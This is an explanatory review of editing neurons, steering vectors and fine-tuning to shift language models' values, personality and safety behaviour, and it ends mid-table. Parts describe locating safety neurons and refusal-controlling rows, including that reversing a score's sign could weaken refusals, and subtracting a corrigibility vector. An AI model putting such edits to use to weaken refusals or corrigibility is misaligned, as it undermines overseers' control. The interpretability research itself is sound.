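# Editing Individual Neurons to Steer the Values of Language Models, Compared with Fine-Tuning and Steering Vectors

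## What values, neurons and steering vectors are

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Neuron editing changes the text a model produces by altering the activity of a few of its internal units while it runs. Researchers have begun to use it to make models lean towards a chosen human value, such as security or benevolence. Fine-tuning and activation steering are better-known techniques for the same purpose. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector, called the steering vector, to the model's internal state. All three techniques require access to the model's internals, so the research relies on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Most of the models studied are small, with roughly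 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

### Schwartz's theory of basic values

Most studies in this area take their list of values from a theory in cross-cultural psychology. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. He derives ten values from the biological needs of individuals, the demands of social interaction, and the survival and welfare needs of groups.

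| Value | Goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Shared: openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards of competence | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
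| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would harm others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is often in contact with | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

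The values form a circle, and the table lists them in order, so universalism at the bottom is next to self-direction at the top. Neighbouring values have similar motives. For example, social power often helps people achieve personal success, and success often helps them gain power. Values on opposite sides conflict, since pursuing success can get in the way of helping others, and seeking novelty undermines old customs. Openness to change is therefore opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz (2022) puts tradition and conformity in a single wedge because they share a broad goal, with tradition further out because it conflicts more strongly with the opposing values. Power and security are neighbours although they belong to different groups, and both help people cope with anxiety about threats.

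Evidence for this structure in humans comes from samples in 67 nations. When local researchers in 18 countries added survey items that they thought the list had missed, the items correlated with the existing values and revealed no new ones. The circle also predicts that if an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the others should fall steadily in both directions around the circle.

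Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, say they applied the theory to language models because it is empirically validated and has a comprehensive structure. The circle can also help experimenters predict side effects. The theory can explain why pushing a model towards achievement would also make its answers favour power, but not why it would make them favour universalism. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, base their measure of side effects partly on this distinction.

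Schwartz's values are beliefs closely linked to emotion. Here, "value" means only a tendency in what a model says, because the experiments on language models don't test for beliefs or emotions. A model expresses security, for example, if its answers tend to favour safety across many questions in which safety competes with something else. Han and colleagues separate the tendencies a model shows without instructions from those it shows when prompted to hold a value, and find that the two have partly different internal causes.

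### The residual stream and the feed-forward layer

Current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The layers come in pairs. An attention layer moves information between tokens, then a feed-forward layer (MLP) processes each token separately. Both read from the stream and add their output to it. That output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has 3,584 coordinates in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model that recurs in this research.

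The units inside the feed-forward layer are its neurons. A layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, and in a standard transformer these layers hold two-thirds of all parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed how to break such a layer down neuron by neuron. Each neuron i has an input vector kᵢ and an output vector oᵢ, both fixed once training ends. The layer takes the dot product of kᵢ with the incoming stream x and passes it through a simple non-linear function f. The result is the neuron's activation mᵢ, a single number that varies from token to token. The layer multiplies each output vector by its activation and adds up the products:

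FF(x) = m₁o₁ + m₂o₂ + … + mₙoₙ, with mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Some models add a constant vector, the bias, to this sum. The methods for finding and editing value neurons all start from the sum. It is also one reason for caution about single neurons, because a layer's output usually combines hundreds of contributions. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues examined, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top choice for the next token was not the top choice of any single neuron in it.

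Most recent models use a gated version of the layer, in which a neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector gᵢ and a linear one uᵢ. Its activation is the product

mᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

where Swish is a smooth function that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. Llama, Qwen and OLMo models work this way, and Gemma uses a close relative. Gating improves performance for reasons that remain poorly understood, as *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) points out; the engineer who introduced these variants credited "divine benevolence".

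The neuron sum also holds for gated layers, since gating changes only how the layer computes mᵢ. But a gated neuron can have a strongly negative activation, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) stress in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, and the layer then subtracts the neuron's output vector from the stream. The same neuron can therefore push towards a value in one sentence and away from it in another, so anyone who edits it has to take the sign of its activation into account.

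### Three ways to change what a model says

Fine-tuning replaces a weight matrix W with a slightly different one:

W → W + ΔW

Training determines ΔW. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example answers, and training makes the model more likely to give them. In preference-based fine-tuning, the data are comparisons between answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely, either directly or through a separate reward model trained to predict the preferences. Both methods can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a variant that trains fewer numbers by freezing W and training two thin matrices whose product is the change, ΔW = BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a LoRA rank of 8, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

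Activation steering changes the residual stream h at some layer while the model runs:

h → h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. The usual way of finding v is to subtract one average from another. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, gave the standard recipe, CAA for short. They took two-option questions about a behaviour such as sycophancy and made two copies of each, one ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other ending in the opposite letter. They ran both copies through the model, recorded the residual stream at the answer letter, and averaged the differences over the whole dataset D:

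v = (1/|D|) × Σ [a(question, positive answer) − a(question, negative answer)]

where a( ) stands for the recorded stream at the chosen layer. Because the two copies differ only in the last letter, most of what they have in common cancels. The experimenters then added v at every token position after the user's prompt.

The results varied by behaviour. In Llama 2 13B Chat, with no system prompt, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept changes by the developers) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector was meant to raise the probability of the sycophantic answer, but slightly lowered it, from 0.63 to 0.60. On open-ended questions, large multipliers made the text worse.

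Later studies of values apply the same subtraction to different data. Han and colleagues average the stream over all tokens of full-length answers, then subtract the mean for answers that do not express the value from the mean for answers that do. In every version, v is the same regardless of context. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls this a major limitation of CAA, because the method does not account for how much of the behaviour the context has already brought out.

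Neuron editing works one step earlier, inside the feed-forward layer. The experimenter picks a small set S of neurons and changes their activations:

mᵢ → mᵢ′ for each neuron i in S

All other activations in the layer stay as they were. The new activation mᵢ′ can be the old one plus a constant, the old one times a constant, or a fixed number. In an early example that predates the work on values, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues looked for neurons in GPT-2 whose output vectors promote words such as "safe" and "thank", picked ten by hand, and set their activations to 3 (*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, 2022). On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. When the researchers used an automatic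 toxicity score to choose the ten neurons, the toxic share fell only to 52.7%, so the choice of neurons accounted for most of the effect.

### How the three methods overlap

The neuron sum makes it possible to translate between the methods. Take a layer with only two neurons and a stream of two coordinates. The output vectors are o₁ = (1, 2) and o₂ = (4, −1), and for the current token the activations are m₁ = 3 and m₂ = 1. The layer's output is

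3 × (1, 2) + 1 × (4, −1) = (7, 5)

Adding 2 to the first activation changes the output to 5 × (1, 2) + 1 × (4, −1) = (9, 9), an increase of (2, 4), or twice o₁. In general, adding d to a neuron's activation adds d times its output vector to the stream. Adding the steering vector (2, 4) just after the layer, without editing the neurons, would produce the same stream, so every later layer would compute the same things. (A few architectures rescale the feed-forward output before adding it to the stream, and there the steering vector needs the same rescaling.) Editing the neurons in S is therefore equivalent to adding a steering vector built from their output vectors.

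A steering vector can also be translated into a neuron edit. The steering vector (9, 0) equals o₁ + 2o₂, so adding 1 to the first activation and 2 to the second reproduces it. A real layer has more neurons than the stream has coordinates, so editing enough of them can reproduce almost any steering vector. With ten neurons, however, the possible changes span at most ten dimensions, out of 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B. The limit on the number of neurons distinguishes a neuron edit from an ordinary, dense steering vector. Whether that limit helps depends on whether the chosen neurons can produce the right directions.

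Unlike a CAA vector, many neuron edits also depend on context. Multiplying an activation by c adds (c − 1)mᵢoᵢ to the stream, which varies with mᵢ. In the example, doubling m₁ adds (3, 6). On a token where m₁ is −1, doubling it adds (−1, −2), which points in the opposite direction, and where m₁ is zero, doubling it adds nothing. Multiplication thus scales the neuron's existing contribution, whereas setting the activation to a fixed number changes the stream most where the activation was furthest from that number.

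The second translation is from activations to weights, since multiplying a neuron's activation by a constant at every token is the same as scaling its output weights by that constant. Doubling m₁ from 3 to 6 gives 6 × (1, 2) + 1 × (4, −1) = (10, 11). Leaving m₁ at 3 and doubling the output vector to (2, 4) gives 3 × (2, 4) + 1 × (4, −1), which is also (10, 11). The results match for every input because the factor of 2 can multiply either the activation or the vector. An experimenter who amplifies fifty neurons by a factor of 7 could therefore write the change into the model file and release an edited model that behaves identically. In fine-tuning notation, this change is a ΔW of rank at most fifty, which a LoRA of rank fifty could express exactly.

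Adding a constant to an activation can also be expressed as a change to the weights. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write full fine-tuning, LoRA and steering as cases of one formula, in which a steering vector is a change to a layer's bias. Editing activations is clearly distinct from editing weights only when the edit follows a rule that fixed weights can't reproduce, such as one whose multiplier depends on the sign of the activation. Yang and colleagues use a rule of this kind.

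Fine-tuning remains useful because it can change any weight, including those in the attention layers and those that determine when a neuron becomes active. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) analyses how far steering can replace it. For small changes, shifting the input to a gated feed-forward layer has an effect of nearly the same form as changing the layer's weights. The only missing term comes from changes to the output weights, which are the weights that neuron scaling alters. A shift applied after the layer can supply that term.

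In their experiments, steering at the end of each block came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% of the parameters. However, those interventions were small trained functions of the model's current state, and a single averaged vector is much cruder. The paper also proves that fine-tuning and steering can each express changes that the other cannot.

Exact arithmetic also doesn't show whether an edited model resembles one that reached the same answer unaided. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering vectors with the changes that occur naturally when a model performs a task. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. At natural size, steering had almost no effect. A vector can evidently force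 an answer without recreating the state that normally leads to it. Since a neuron edit is a steering vector, the same doubt applies to neuron edits until someone measures their size.

### Probes, superposition and scoring

To find the neurons that matter for a value, researchers usually need its direction in the residual stream first. Subtracting averages is one way to get it, and a linear probe is another. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the stream h for a text and estimates the probability that the text expresses the value:

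P = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and training fits w and b to labelled examples. The weight vector w then serves as the direction for the value, and researchers can rank neurons by how closely their output vectors align with it. An accurate probe shows that the stream contains information about the value, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses that information.

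Such a ranking is harder to interpret if a single neuron represents several unrelated features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain how this can result from what they call superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by assigning them nearly perpendicular directions, provided that few of the features occur at once. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a research note, argues that a neuron can also represent several features for other reasons, for instance because the features lie along perpendicular directions that do not coincide with the neurons.

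In the two-neuron example, suppose the first coordinate of the stream stood for security and the second for power. Adding 2 to the first neuron's activation would add (2, 4) to the stream, raising security by 2 and power by 4. Any other strength would still change power twice as much as security, because the neuron's output vector fixes the ratio. To change only one of them, the experimenter would need a different neuron, or a second one to cancel the unwanted change.

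The studies that follow often use MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects across the sciences and humanities, to check whether an edit has damaged a model's general ability. Researchers also often use it to decide how strong an edit can be. Han and colleagues raised the strength of their interventions as far as they could without the MMLU score falling by 5 points, and chose a multiplier of 7 for neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. A small MMLU loss in such a study partly reflects the rule for picking the strength. MMLU can also miss damage to longer writing, since the model only chooses among given answers.

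The second is scoring by a judge model. Open-ended answers have no answer key, so researchers give them to another language model with instructions for grading. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how much of a behaviour each answer showed, on a scale from 1 to 10. Yang and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini to compute a control success rate, the share of answers that put the target value first, over 100 questions for each of Schwartz's ten values. They score fluency separately. This helps because a judge that sees only the finished text can have trouble telling a weak preference from a strong one expressed in broken prose. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of weight changes, LoRA and steering vectors in two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. For each method, the preference for the target concept rose roughly in proportion to strength at first and then levelled off, while the ability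 to produce a coherent, relevant answer was highest near zero strength and declined as the intervention grew stronger.

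## What safety fine-tuning changes inside a model

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, but its effect on behaviour could depend on only a few neurons. If so, finding and editing those neurons would be a quicker way to get the same effect. Researchers have studied this mainly in safety training, by comparing a model's neurons before and after. This also matters for personality and values, where studies of neuron editing use fine-tuning as a baseline.

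The two main studies both look at direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference-based fine-tuning that needs no separate reward model. Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. For either answer, define

r(y) = log [P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x)]

which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. Training then minimises

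loss = −log σ(β × [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)])

where σ is the function used in linear probes and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. It depends only on the probabilities of whole answers, so it leaves open which neurons change.

### Safety neurons

The idea of safety neurons comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They took Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, trained each on ordinary conversations, and then applied DPO with about 42,500 comparisons between more and less harmful answers. This gave them a supervised model and a DPO model to compare. The supervised model answered 200 prompts, and both models then processed the same answers, so that differences in wording could not cause differences in activation. Each neuron received a change score:

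change score of neuron i = √(average over tokens of (mᵢ in the DPO model − mᵢ in the supervised model)²)

The score measures how much training changed a neuron's activation. It doesn't account for the direction of the change or the neuron's output vector, so a high score alone doesn't link a neuron to safety.

To test for that link, the researchers used activation patching, which means copying activations from one run into another and observing how the behaviour changes. They did this afresh for every token:

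1. Run the DPO model on the text so far and record the activations of the selected neurons.
2. Run the supervised model on the same text, but overwrite those neurons' activations with the recorded ones.
3. Add the token that the patched model predicts to the text, and return to step 1.

Patching the 20,000 neurons with the highest change scores made the supervised models much safer. The table gives average scores from a model trained to rate harmfulness, where lower is safer. The first scores are for BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions, and the last column is for HarmBench, a second benchmark.

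| Model | Share of neurons patched | Supervised | Patched | DPO | Share of DPO's gain recovered | Same share on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.7% | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4% | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% | 82% |
| Gemma 7B | 2.9% | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% | 71% |

Chen and colleagues report that patching achieved over 90% of DPO's safety performance. That figure is the patched score divided by the DPO score, which overstates the patch's effect because Gemma's supervised model already scored 60% by this measure before patching. The last two columns instead show how much of the improvement from the supervised model to the DPO model the patch recovered. This share ranges from 67% to 104% across the three models and four benchmarks. The abstract of the later version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, extends the 90% figure to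 "various red-teaming benchmarks", but in the 2024 results all three models reached that figure on only two of the four benchmarks.

The choice of neurons mattered. Patching 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect on safety. Moving the block of 20,000 neurons further down the ranking also quickly eliminated the effect. The patch barely changed perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rose from 5.2 to 5.3 in Mistral and from 7.5 to 7.6 in Gemma.

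However, the training method limits what this experiment can show about fine-tuning in general. The researchers used (IA)³, which leaves the original weights alone and learns one multiplier for each neuron's activation. The training was therefore itself an edit to every neuron in the model. Patching all the neurons would have reproduced the DPO model exactly, since the two models differed in nothing else. The experiment shows that about 5% of the neurons account for most of the effect when training can act only through neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change the attention layers, and Chen and colleagues say that the impact of ordinary fine-tuning on safety neurons is unknown.

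Attention layers may matter a good deal. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, defined neurons more broadly, to include parts of the attention layers. The safety neurons they found made up less than 1% of the model's parameters and were mostly in attention layers. Training only these neurons sharply reduced harmful answers.

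### Neurons that safety shares with helpfulness

Despite their name, "safety neurons" do not appear to be devoted to safety. Chen and colleagues looked up the words that the top neurons' output vectors promote and found food terms, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety, so someone searching for these neurons by their apparent meaning would have missed them.

The researchers also applied DPO with comparisons that rewarded helpfulness, and ranked the neurons again. The new ranking correlated strongly with the safety ranking, while rankings for reasoning and information extraction correlated much less with either. About 15,000 neurons ranked near the top for both safety and helpfulness. Copying their activations from the helpfulness-trained Llama 2 into the safety-trained one raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 points and its harmfulness score by 9.7. Copying in the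 other direction lowered harmfulness by 12.9 and helpfulness by 3.5. Mistral and Gemma showed the same trade-off.

The two kinds of training thus need different activations from the same neurons, so in neuron editing, choosing the new activations matters as much as choosing the neurons. An edit that gets the activations wrong can strengthen one behaviour at the expense of another.

*Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) identifies a small group of neurons that regulate safety across several languages, and tests their causal role by activating and suppressing them. Because the languages share these neurons, safety training in English could carry over to languages with less training data.

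### How little the toxic neurons explain

An alternative way to choose neurons is by what they write into the stream. Lee and colleagues had argued in 2024 that DPO makes GPT-2 less toxic by dampening a few neurons whose output vectors promote toxic words. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this explanation in GPT-2 Medium, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. (They are a different team from the Yang and colleagues who edit value neurons.)

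They applied DPO with 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. They also trained a linear probe to find a toxicity direction and picked the 256 neurons whose output vectors aligned best with it. They then set each of these neurons in the original model to its average activation after DPO. If the earlier explanation were right, this should have removed most of the toxicity that DPO removes. It achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The explanation therefore did best in the GPT-2 family, for which Lee and colleagues had proposed it, and accounted for almost none of the reduction in Llama and Gemma.

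The estimated share depends on the method. Two earlier versions of the work estimated it without patching, by measuring how far the neurons' contributions moved along the toxicity direction. *Toxic Neurons Aren’t Enough to Explain DPO* gives 4.9%, and *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* gives 31.8%. Even the highest estimate attributes about two-thirds of the effect to other neurons.

The rest came from small shifts throughout the feed-forward layers. DPO hardly altered the output vectors, which kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their old versions, but activations changed across all neurons. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation times the component of its output vector along w:

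contribution of neuron i = mᵢ (oᵢ · w) / ‖w‖

In each model, 52 to 58% of neurons shifted in a way that lowered this contribution, and the other 42 to 48% shifted in a way that raised it. The toxicity of a neuron's output vector was almost uncorrelated with the change in its activation (at most 0.004 in any model), and Yang, Sondej and colleagues describe the shifts as largely random. Even a very slight bias in these shifts can add up over several hundred thousand neurons.

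When the researchers copied only the shifts in the wrong direction into the original model, its average toxicity score rose from 0.496 to 0.536 in Llama and from 0.545 to 0.853 in GPT-2. Copying only the helpful shifts made GPT-2 and Mistral less toxic than DPO had. *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks* (2026) similarly reports that, in training against adversarial prompts, updating certain neurons along with the rest hinders the safety gains.

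### An edit that imitates the training

If half of DPO's shifts work against its goal, an edit that moves every neuron the right way should need less total change. Yang, Sondej and colleagues built one that requires only the toxicity direction and the model's own activations:

mᵢ′ = mᵢ − α|mᵢ| if oᵢ · w > 0 (the output vector points towards toxicity)

mᵢ′ = mᵢ + α|mᵢ| if oᵢ · w < 0 (the output vector points away from it)

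They set α to 0.01, so each activation changed by 1%. This is enough because the changes all push in one direction, while the neurons' original contributions largely cancel. Suppose 10,000 neurons each contribute either +1 or −1 to toxicity at random. The total will typically be about 100 above or below zero, since the standard deviation of such a sum is the square root of 10,000. Lowering every contribution by 0.01 reduces the total by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, which is as large as the typical size of the total.

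The table compares editing 55% of the neurons to two alternatives, DPO and a steering vector that subtracts the toxicity direction at the last layer. F1 measures how well the model's words match those of real Wikipedia sentences, so higher is better.

| Model | Toxicity, original | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, steering vector | Toxicity, neuron edit | F1, original | F1, DPO | F1, neuron edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
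| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.310 | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.216 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.350 | 0.125 | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.202 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.196 |

The edit reduced toxicity as much as DPO in Llama and more than DPO in the other models. It lowered F1 by 5 to 13%, against at most 2% for DPO, but DPO raised perplexity noticeably and the edit hardly raised it at all. The steering vector did worst on toxicity in every model, but it acted at only one layer while the edit acted in all of them, so the comparison is weak evidence about steering vectors in general.

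This method edits about 250,000 neurons in Llama, or 55% of them, rather than a small set. It also relies on a single direction for toxicity, which may be too simple. In GPT-2, Yang, Sondej and colleagues found separate directions for curses, mild insults and sexual terms. About three-quarters of the output vectors they examined pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from another, so the same edit to a neuron could reduce one kind of toxicity and increase another.

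### Whether the two findings conflict

One study recovers most of a safety gain with 5% of the neurons, and the other finds the effect of training spread over most of the model. Both can be true, because a small set of changes can be enough even when training made many more. Suppose training shifts ten neurons. Six each lower toxicity by 2 and four each raise it by 2, for a net change of −12 + 8 = −4. Copying just two of the helpful shifts also gives −4, without the other eight changes.

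Patching also copies the effects of changes that training made in earlier layers, not just the changes to the selected neurons themselves, because a neuron's activation depends on the layers before it. This matters most in the later layers, which contained most of the safety neurons in Llama 2 and Mistral.

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why direct preference optimization (DPO) changes so few weights. Their analysis treats the model as linear in small weight changes. In that approximation, DPO adjusts each weight by the difference between the change that would make the preferred answer more likely and the change that would make the rejected answer more likely. Where the two changes are the same, they cancel and the weight does not change. Tests on GPT-2 and on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters confirmed the pattern. Changing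 few weights can still affect many neurons, because each altered weight can influence every layer after it.

Some disagreement remains over how many neurons must be patched to reproduce DPO's effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, Yang, Sondej and colleagues patched about 61,000 neurons that had positive activations, toxic output vectors and a helpful shift. This recovered only 3% of the effect, no more than patching the 256 most toxic neurons did. Reaching 85% took about 240,000 neurons. In the safety-neuron study, patching 20,000 neurons was enough to recover a similar share.

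This gap probably arises partly because one study selected the neurons that changed most and the other selected every neuron of a given type. The patches also differed, as Chen and colleagues copied a fresh activation for each token, whereas Yang, Sondej and colleagues used one average for all tokens, which discards any change that depends on context. The models, training methods and training goals differed too. Ranking the neurons in the toxicity models by change score and patching the top 20,000 would help separate these causes, but neither study did this.

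### Different methods find different neurons

Even where a small set is sufficient, other sets may be too. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods of ranking neurons in five base models, then used five of those methods to make four instruction-tuned models refuse more harmful requests. They use "neuron" to mean a row of a weight matrix, and their edit sets the row to zero. Most of the rows selected in Llama 3.1 8B were gate or linear input vectors in the feed-forward layers. Zeroing either vector makes the corresponding feed-forward neuron's activation zero, so the edit mostly switches off neurons in the usual sense.

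The two main ranking methods trace a model's output back to its parts. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes credit for the output backwards one layer at a time, and integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity along a path of gradually changing inputs. The researchers applied both to the model's preference for opening with a refusal, using 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They then zeroed the rows that specifically promoted compliance with harmful prompts, while sparing those important for general language. Reversing the sign of the score could in principle weaken refusals instead.

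In Llama 3.1 8B, the edits raised refusal of prompts about hate and crime to between 82 and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. Editing random rows from the same layers was much less effective. In one comparison on crime prompts, refusal was 26% with random rows and 93% with the selected ones. Yet the two methods selected almost entirely different rows, and only 3 to 6% of the rows that either method ranked in its top 1% were ranked there by both. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows can produce refusal, and they explicitly do not claim that any of these sets is necessary.

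Their results also suggest that a ranking can be stable and still be wrong. Ranking rows by average activation gave nearly the same order from 8 text samples as from 128, with a correlation of 0.994. But zeroing the top-ranked rows reduced refusal of hate prompts from 49% to 12%, the opposite of the intended effect. Chen and colleagues had found that their safety neurons overlapped by more than 95% across five training runs. That shows their ranking is reproducible, but the evidence that the neurons are causally important comes from the patching.

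Increasing refusal also had side effects. On a harder set of harmless prompts that look harmful, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, fell by 22 to 34 percentage points after the hate and crime edits. For medical and legal prompts, the methods had to zero up to 10% of all rows to have much effect. Zeroing 10% lowered the model's MMLU score by about 45 points and left it unable to solve any of the mathematics problems.

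## Editing personality neurons compared with fine-tuning

*Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (Deng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few studies to compare neuron editing with all its main alternatives. The researchers asked Llama 3 8B Instruct the same questions under neuron editing, LoRA fine-tuning, a steering vector and prompts. They found the personality neurons by contrasting the model's activity under opposite descriptions, and later studies use the same contrast to find neurons for values.

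### How traits differ from values

The study uses the Big Five, the most widely researched set of personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). Each trait has a high and a low pole, such as extraverted and introverted.

A trait describes how a person tends to think, feel and behave, whereas a value is a goal that the person considers important. In *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi illustrate the difference with creativity. People with the trait think and act creatively, while people who value creativity want to be creative but may never act on it. Their meta-analysis of 60 studies compared the Big Five with Schwartz's ten values and found consistent but generally modest correlations. The results supported their prediction that openness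 would have the closest links with values, because it is largely about thinking, and that neuroticism would have almost none, because it is largely emotional. *The Big Five personality factors and personal values*, an earlier study of 246 students, found that openness was associated with self-direction and universalism, agreeableness with benevolence and tradition, extraversion with achievement and stimulation, and conscientiousness with achievement and conformity.

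Openness is therefore the most useful trait for predicting how neuron editing might work for values, and neuroticism is the least useful. Traits and values are also less distinct in a language model than in a person, since experimenters infer both from what the model writes.

### Finding and editing the neurons

Deng and colleagues built a dataset of 180,000 items, about 36,000 per trait. Each item pairs a personality description with a question about a situation. They used ChatGPT to generate both, based on a standard 300-item personality questionnaire and everyday topics such as technology and the arts. The questions pose dilemmas, because very different people give similar answers to questions like "What do you usually do at the weekend?" Five human raters checked a sample of 400 questions and 50 descriptions, and a majority of them accepted at least 90% in every category.

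The search looks only at a neuron's gate output, nᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · x), which is one of the two factors in its activation. It has three steps:

1. The model answers the questions under descriptions of the high pole and of the low pole.
2. For each neuron and each pole, the researchers compute the activation probability Pᵢ, the share of generated tokens at which nᵢ is above zero.
3. They take the difference δᵢ = Pᵢ(high) − Pᵢ(low). A neuron with δᵢ above 10 percentage points counts as a high-pole neuron, and one with δᵢ below −10 points as a low-pole neuron.

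To push the model towards the high pole, the edit silences the low-pole neurons and raises the high-pole ones at every token:

nᵢ′ = min(0, nᵢ) for low-pole neurons

nᵢ′ = nᵢ + γ × a₉₅ × f(δᵢ) for high-pole neurons, with f(δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(|δ| − 0.15)))

Here a₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's unedited output, γ sets the overall strength (1.4 by default), and f gives more weight to neurons with a larger difference. To push towards the low pole, the method swaps the roles of the two groups.

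If a neuron is active on 60% of tokens in extraverted answers and 45% in introverted ones, then δ is 0.15, f is 0.5, and the edit adds 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 times a₉₅. For a neuron at the threshold, the edit still adds 0.53 times a₉₅, so even the selected neurons with the smallest δ get a large increase. When the researchers removed f and treated all selected neurons equally, trait scores hardly changed but fluency fell for most traits.

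The rule doesn't change the other factor of the activation, uᵢ · x. When that factor is negative, raising the gate output pushes in the direction opposite to the neuron's output vector. The search also ignores this sign, since it only counts how often the gate is open. The method presumably works because uᵢ · x has a consistent sign often enough across thousands of neurons.

Deng and colleagues report around 20,000 neurons per trait. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, re-ran the method on the same model and counted between 10,278 and 31,790 neurons for each pole of a trait, averaging about 21,700. Every edit changes the neurons for both poles, so it alters roughly 43,000 neurons, or 9% of those in the model. This is a sizeable share, though far fewer than fine-tuning can affect.

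Most of the selected neurons were in the later layers. But when Deng and colleagues edited only a few layers at a time, the middle layers had the most influence on agreeableness and neuroticism, so the number of selected neurons in a layer was a poor guide to its influence.

### Trait scores and human rankings

The test used about 450 new questions. ChatGPT rated how well each answer matched the intended pole of the trait, from 1 to 5. The trait score is the sum of the average ratings for the two poles, so the maximum is 10. An unedited model scores about 6 because a neutral answer gets about 3 for either pole. Zheng and colleagues measured 5.99 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

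The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The detailed prompt is a description of the trait that ChatGPT wrote, and the simple prompt uses a single adjective. The steering vector is made with ActAdd, an early method that uses opposing prompts to compute a change to the residual stream at one layer.

| | Neuron editing | LoRA fine-tuning | Steering vector | Detailed prompt | Simple prompt |
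|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 8.50 | 9.66 | 8.52 | 9.21 | 6.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 9.25 | 9.23 | 6.61 | 9.24 | 9.24 |
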